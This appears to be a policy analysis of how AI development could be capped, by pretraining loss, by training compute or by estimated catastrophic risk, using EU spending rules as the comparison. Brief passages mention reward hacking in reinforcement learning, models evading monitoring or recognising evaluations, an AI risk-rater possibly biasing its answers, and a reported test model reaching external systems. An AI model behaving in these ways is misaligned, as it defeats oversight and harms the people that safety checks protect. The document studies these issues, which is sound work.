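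Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had given an extreme example two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes to training have legitimate purposes.

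Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to earn a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A government can similarly get around a spending rule through weak tax collection, but this only adds to the deficit, whereas Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning would be riskier than the pretraining it replaced.

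### How much would a perplexity limit slow down?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates how much the first objection matters. He studied reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best models he studied (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit that froze perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, leaving about 7 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. Progress could be faster than this, because companies under a limit would put more money and effort into reinforcement learning than those in Ivanov's data did.

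Halving the speed would still be a considerable effect. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support the proposal though they share several of Kaplan's concerns. They treat its failure to cover reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If such a company then broke the agreement, or the limit were relaxed, it could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They accept that nearly every way of slowing AI development has this problem, and they want limits on research into pretraining methods as well.

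Differences between companies' scales are easier to deal with. Each developer measures loss on its own data, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI and the same loss at Anthropic mean different things. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its loss. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 90, and both predict the whole passage equally well, the first might have a loss of 0.90 and the second 1.00. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion caused by different token counts.

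Companies could also start without a common scale. The EU limits the growth of each country's own net expenditure, and an AI agreement could limit how much the loss of each developer's models may fall in a year on its own fixed test set. The developers would then have to agree on which falls on different sets are equivalent, which is a smaller task than making every score comparable.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

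Kaplan would keep loss as one indicator and add three others: a capability score after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because they cannot otherwise check unreleased models.

These measures would detect the gains that perplexity misses, but the first two are tested capabilities, which developers control less and learn about later. The third requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody observes. The EU's calculation of net expenditure has the same weakness where it relies on the estimated yield of a tax measure. Larger errors may be worth accepting if the alternative is to measure only half the problem accurately, though they would give companies more to dispute when a limit starts to bind.

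Kaplan links his measures to a proposal by Amodei that would bind something simpler. A company would not use a model that advances the frontier for AI research until a set number of days after training it. In late November, Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, out of concern about AI systems that improve themselves. A company fully controls both kinds of delay and knows in advance how long each will last. Outsiders would still need access to its internal records to confirm that its researchers had not used the new model.

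## Does compute track catastrophic risk as spending tracks debt?

A quantity is worth limiting if the people under the limit control it and if it reliably determines the outcome that matters. Spending meets the second condition because it adds directly to debt. If a government spends another €10 billion and leaves taxes alone, it borrows another €10 billion. Some of the money may come back as tax revenue if the economy grows, and economists dispute how much, but few doubt that the extra spending raises debt, or roughly by how much.

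No equation connects training compute with catastrophe as one connects spending with debt. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. The first link is a pattern that researchers have found in past models, and the second depends largely on how people use the model. Even *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of compute as a basis for regulation, calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

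### From compute to capability

In 2020 an OpenAI paper with Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, as lead author reported that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as its developers use more compute. Researchers call such a pattern a scaling law. In its simplest form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the best-known graphs hide these diminishing returns because both axes are logarithmic.

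Nothing guarantees that the pattern will continue, or that a developer can measure it with little compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Capabilities also follow loss less regularly than loss follows compute. Heim and Koessler report that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some cases performance recovered with further scaling, and that some abilities appear abruptly. A regulator who knew a model's exact training compute would still have only a rough idea of what it could do.

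### Better algorithms and better data

The link also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If developers need a third as many operations as they did a year ago to reach a given capability, efficiency has tripled, and a training run with the same number of operations has three times the effective compute.

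For some time, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, based on a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher, and they vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about nine for the most efficient models, with a range of three to 40. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months.

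The most recent figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower, at about 2.5 times a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier estimates, but half the weight goes to an estimate of the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. That estimate starts from the falling prices of models with downloadable weights and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, a method that *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes. The higher estimates come closer to measuring what matters for a cap on training, though they rest on weaker data.

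One reason for the disagreement is that few developers publish how much compute they used. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. That gap more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than a trend, which would mean an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for a given capability.

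Comparing models trained with equal compute gives a more believable rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020), but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year from this comparison. It suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, because the designs of older and newer models differ too little to explain it.

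### A cap that has to shrink

Suppose a government caps training at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After three years, a developer who trains at the cap can train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, 27 times the cap. To hold effective compute constant, the government has to cut the cap by two thirds each year, to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, then 1.1 × 10^25 and then 3.7 × 10^24.

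The necessary cut depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after three years under a fixed cap | Yearly cut that holds it constant | Cap after three years of such cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 16 times higher | 60% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times (the older estimate) | 27 times higher | 67% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1,000 times higher | 90% | 10^23 |
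| 60 times (MIRI) | 216,000 times higher | 98% | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the government cuts the cap by two thirds a year and the true gain is tenfold a year, effective compute still rises 37-fold in three years. If the true gain is 2.5-fold a year, effective compute falls by about 42% over the same period, and developers lose capabilities that the government meant to allow.

The EU's spending ceilings have a similar weakness because they rely on an estimate of potential growth, but revisions to that estimate are usually small. Estimates of AI efficiency differ by a factor of more than 20 for a single year, and the error compounds each year.

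A limit on effective compute would still require someone to measure the efficiency gain, and the result depends on the model and test used as the baseline. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. They see it as a tool for companies, which have the data to calculate it.

Even a fixed cap would slow the most advanced developers considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a fixed cap would reduce this to threefold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier,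 the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A fixed cap would therefore do more to hold back new capabilities than to stop small developers from reproducing older ones.

### Routes around a training limit

Developers can also raise a model's capability in ways that a count of its training compute partly or wholly misses.

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation alone does not take developers beyond the best available teacher, so it would matter less under a cap that no existing model exceeds. But under a cap as low as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, which leading models passed years ago, developers could keep transferring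 the abilities of existing models into smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning has changed which compute regulators need to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. A year later, according to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. Regulators can fix this by counting both stages, as California's law does. It is harder for them to account for developers who get more from each operation by moving compute between the stages. For example, GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

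The third route is to let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute at this stage improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much in pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In an earlier version of his paper, Ord warned that this could "derail" governance by compute thresholds, which he changed to "potentially undermine" in the later version.

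Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the claim on published benchmark results. The author was on a fellowship at MIRI, which proposes such limits, but the data give some support to both sides. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times more compute in use, although those two token counts imply only about 14. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and using more tokens stopped helping beyond a certain point. A model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore not match one trained with 10^27 just by using more tokens.

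These averages are less reassuring about misuse. A company serving millions of users cannot easily pay 14 or 25 times as much for each answer, but someone who needs help with a single attack might be able to. Ord argues that if a few expensive answers are enough to help with a weapon, more models become dangerous.

Ord's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could let a model think for a long time, train a new model on the best results, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe this in public data, but found that the cost of running one standard set of tests had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such training data much cheaper to produce. A compute limit could count the operations used to generate the data, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act already includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute.

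### Would a cap slow algorithmic research too?

Better algorithms could make a compute cap less effective over time, so it matters whether the cap also slows research into them. That depends on how much of the research needs large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and they estimate that all innovations together gave less than a hundredfold.

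They trace most of the difference to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On this account, measured efficiency rose fast largely because companies kept training bigger models. A fixed cap would slow those gains, so the necessary yearly cuts would be smaller than in the table.

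The evidence for this is weak at large scales. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, while their headline results extrapolate to 10^23, a hundred thousand times higher. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

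Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also expect a shortage of compute to slow algorithmic progress. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so the length of task that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to compute. But they assume that better software alone could not keep progress accelerating.

Tadepalli models that possibility by holding the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed while AI systems take over more of the research and become cheaper to run. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, which a cap would restrict.

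How badly researchers need that compute is disputed. Tadepalli cites a study that estimated how easily research labour can replace it. When the study counted all research compute, replacement looked easy, with an elasticity of 2.58. When it counted only experiments at the largest scale, the elasticity was about zero, so no number of extra researchers could make up for missing compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If he is right, researchers under a cap would have no way to find out which of their many ideas work on large models.

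A cap would therefore probably slow algorithmic research without stopping it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that a cap lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview the fairly small group of people able to advance the frontier. Barnett accepts that this would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

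### From capability to harm

A capable model does harm only if someone misuses it, if it fails in a setting where people depend on it, or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the case of misuse, the number of extra successful attacks in a year is roughly:

extra successes = attempts × share of attackers who can use the model × rise in their chance of success

The same model, trained with the same compute, can raise or lower risk depending on who can use it and when. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year on power grids, and a new model would raise the chance that each attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%. If all the attackers can use it, there are on average two extra successes a year. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and blocks nine attackers out of ten, the average is 0.2 extra successes. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can often remove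 the safeguards, and the average rises back towards two. If grid operators get the model first and repair enough weaknesses to cut every attacker's chance to 0.5%, average successes fall from 1 a year before the model existed to 0.5.

Heim and Koessler group such influences under three headings: whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, how many capable and willing attackers there are, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Alignment also affects risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) gives a hypothetical example of two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, though the safety-trained model is much less dangerous. Hooker also points out that risk depends on the whole system. A modest model with search tools, or with sensitive biological data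 in its prompt, can do things it cannot do alone.

It can even be unclear whether more capable models are riskier. They make fewer mistakes, but people rely on them more, so each mistake can do more damage. Heim and Koessler think nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

The two-thirds cut in the example above would hold capability constant, not risk. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. If society's defences improve, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Public debt needs no comparable adjustment, because a borrowed euro adds a euro to the debt whatever the government spends it on.

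### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend regulating by training compute mainly on practical grounds. Anyone with a model's specifications or its hardware records can easily calculate the compute used to train it. Large training runs are expensive, so developers have good reason to estimate their compute carefully beforehand, which allows a rule to apply before a dangerous model exists. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

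Compute is also harder to game than a capability test. For a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a test. Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

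This concentration has become extreme at the top of the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Barnett adds that a handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A government monitoring compute would therefore have far fewer places to inspect than a tax authority does.

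However, only large training runs have these advantages, and a cap that has to shrink will eventually restrict smaller runs too. Even at 2024 prices, a 10^26 run costs less than 1% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

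The same arithmetic applies to the invented lab that trains for 90 days on 20,000 chips. If efficiency triples every year, then after about six and a half years the same run needs only 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, this takes about three years. It takes considerably longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that gains are much smaller at small scale. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

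### The critics, and what a cap would add

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, the scores of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), Hooker renewed her criticism of scaling in *On the slow death of scaling*.

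This shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but it is weaker evidence against using compute as a guide. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a small model trained on enough text can use a lot of compute. Better methods also help large models, so a developer who applies the newest methods with ten times the compute will normally still get the stronger model, as Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest.

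Hooker's complaints about measurement are easier to meet, because clearer definitions would resolve most of them. In 2024, rules did not specify how to count the compute used for a model made of several specialised parts, or for several models that developers train separately and then combine. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could have avoided that threshold by keeping such data below half of the total.

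She would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An automatic threshold is suitable for selecting the year's most advanced models for inspection, but it would make a poor cap because the limit would rise whenever the whole industry used more compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They would use compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then test those models to decide which safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute the same limited role. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests. That is a good answer to Hooker, but it does not justify a cap, which would ban the harmless model outright. Missing a dangerous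 model would be a worse mistake, because a model just below the cap would be legal, and no test would follow unless another rule required one.

Barnett's argument for a cap does not depend on compute tracking risk closely. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it, and other countries cannot verify that every copy is gone. Governments therefore have far more control before training than afterwards, even if they know less about the danger beforehand. Acting so early requires a wide safety margin, which means banning many models that would have done no harm. The EU can be less cautious with its spending paths because when a path turns out too loose, the country ends up with more debt than planned, and the next plan can include a larger adjustment.

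## Can a limit on estimated AI risk be enforced?

Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. A government could instead limit risk directly, for example by banning the release of any model that would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. To enforce such a risk threshold, someone has to estimate each model's risk, and most of the problems with enforcement come from that step.

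### What a risk limit gets right

A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm to society. Compute and capabilities are only proxies for harm, so thresholds based on them can lead regulators to restrict a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues consider this direct link to harm the main advantage of risk thresholds. They add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets regulators hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other.

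Developers could also choose the cheapest way to make their models safe. One might screen its users, another might keep its model's weights private, and a third might delay release until defences improve. Regulators would not have to prescribe safety measures that could soon be out of date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters, suggests how much safeguards could reduce the risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that capability, the estimate was only 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers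 and orders. A limit on estimated risk would take this roughly threefold difference into account.

However, an AI developer controls only one of those two safeguards. If lawmakers repealed the screening duty, the estimated risk of the developer's model would rise even though the developer had changed nothing, much as a recession raises a government's deficit.

### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

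Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. They consider a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

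Engineers can work with such targets because they have decades of failure records for pumps, valves and engines. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced how failed parts and human errors could combine to damage a reactor core, and calculated the total probability from the probability of each. Operating experience provides a further check, since 10,000 aircraft in constant flight would log a billion hours in about eleven years. AI developers have neither kind of record. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the engineering method assumes people can list in advance how a system might fail. A general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings, its errors can look like correct answers, and the catastrophes in question have not yet happened.

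### Building an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate the risk without such records. For attacks by people who misuse AI, they calculate:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Each model begins with a scenario that combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against a small company. The categories allow 560 combinations, so the researchers model only a few that are plausible and representative. They split each attack into steps that must all succeed, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For each quantity, they first estimate a value without AI, using incident reports and past cases.

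To estimate what AI adds, they use results from standard cybersecurity tests. They ask experts how likely a step would be to succeed if the attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task, then repeat the question for harder tasks. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

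The test result only indicates what the model can do, and experts have to judge how much harm would follow. Their judgement has known biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a kind of failure because a recent case was in the news.

Even modest uncertainty at each step adds up quickly. Suppose an assessor estimates the chance that a new model leads to a catastrophic attack on a power grid within a year, using these invented figures:

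| Step | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts an attack with the model's help | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| The group gets into the grid's control systems | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| The operators fail to stop the attack in time | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| All three | 0.04% | 0.4% | 5% |

Each range spans only a factor of five, but the highest total is 125 times the lowest. If the limit is 1% a year, the model complies according to the best guess, but its risk is five times the limit according to the highest total.

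To reach either extreme, the assessor has to be wrong in the same direction three times. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and an equally confident range for the total would span a factor of about 16:

5^√3 ≈ 16

But Jackson and colleagues think that assuming independence is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so an assessor who underestimates its ability at one step is likely to underestimate it at the next. The width of the realistic range is therefore between 16-fold and 125-fold. Assessors could include these connections explicitly in the risk model, but a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs.

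The total also leaves out every scenario that nobody modelled. Participants at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts therefore thought that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is enough for comparing safeguards, but a limit requires an upper bound.

### Published estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. The AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. It appeared to lower the damage in the other two, partly because of how the team produced the numbers.

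Too few human experts were available to estimate everything. The team approached 43, but only nine agreed, and they covered a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the rest, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. In the one scenario that both assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use AI to judge the danger of AI, since a capable enough model might bias its answers.

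The human estimates became more uncertain as the assumed capabilities grew, so a risk limit would be least reliable for the most advanced models. Murray and colleagues published their figures so experts could see where they disagree, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Surveys of experts produce an even wider spread. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference. If the law limited this risk to 0.1% a year, the first group would put it at least 20 times below the limit and the second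 at least ten times above.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10%, assuming no new safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much easier to reach.

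A regulator would also struggle to combine these figures. If each of the 18 risks independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. That is probably too high because the categories overlap, but the regulator could not tell by how much from the separate figures. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

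Estimates also vary widely among prominent individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster, from 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of these people gave no time frame, and they do not all mean the same thing by disaster.

### When tests and trials disagree

Better evidence could narrow these ranges, but the evidence so far has surprised the experts in both directions. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models, several with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks:

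| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Most respondents overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, and the virologists were furthest off. All three median forecasts also predicted that AI would raise the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. However, if the two groups were about equal in size, only five people succeeded in one and four in the other, which is too few to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances.

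Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had erred in the other direction. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that this ability would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A regulator who relied on the troubleshooting test would therefore have multiplied the risk estimate by five. The laboratory trial, which used models from the same year, led respondents to cut their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Both results may be right, because answering questions about experiments is different from helping a beginner perform them. But a limit needs a single number, and there is no agreed way to combine the two results. More encouragingly, respondents' estimates moved much closer together once they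 had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

Tests can also miss how a model behaves. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models may recognise an evaluation and that developers may tailor models to the tests. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and started rewriting its safety framework. Any risk estimate that assumed the test environment was secure was too low.

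### An estimate that nobody can prove wrong

If the limit on the power-grid risk is 0.2% a year, the best guess of 0.4% exceeds it. The developer can halve the risk with better safeguards, or it can assume that grid operators would fail to stop an attack 10% of the time instead of 20%. Either change brings the estimate to 0.2%, but the second requires no work. Since 10% is within the plausible range, an inspector cannot call it false. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could get the results they want in this way, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

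The Dutch government did something similar when it took the higher of two inflation forecasts for each year of its spending plan. But the Commission calculates the EU's default path itself, and the actual inflation figures are available within a year or so. An AI developer would estimate its own risk, and there would be no later figures to check the estimate against. If it reports a yearly risk of 0.1% and the true risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 90%, compared with 99% if the report is accurate. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the developer was right, and a catastrophe would show that it was wrong only after the harm was done.

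Estimates of smaller, more frequent harms are easier to check. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold and the damage hardly changes, Murray and colleagues would review the model. Such a review could expose poor methods, but a method that predicts common ransomware attacks well may still fail for a kind of attack that has never happened.

The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and about weak points in society. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. They recommend that regulators and outside parties closely supervise how developers apply broad safety principles,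 and that governments quickly build their own expertise.

### How the EU's Code and OpenAI define acceptable risk

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, covers the most advanced models. Under this chapter, signatories identify a model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

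CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must define these criteria in advance, in measurable tiers based on capabilities, so that they cannot decide to accept more risk just before a release. This makes the limit harder to change but does not constrain the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that a fixed limit even strengthens the incentive to underestimate risk. A company may also change the limit by updating its framework, provided it records how and why. An EU government, by contrast, needs the Council's approval to change its spending path.

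The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed the rules would apply to only five to 15 companies, so they expected each company to need a lot of supervision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk but sets no maximum. It sorts models into three tiers by capability. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, when it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier, drawing on tests, outside experts and other evidence.

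An outsider could not easily show that OpenAI had broken such a rule, because people can disagree about what counts as meaningful. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a company group advises on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Koessler and colleagues had warned that risk estimates can create a similar problem, because developers who measure the risk they add against what they expect from competitors can each justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

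### Using risk to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and then mainly test for those capabilities. The EU similarly uses its debt analysis to set a spending path and then checks spending against that path.

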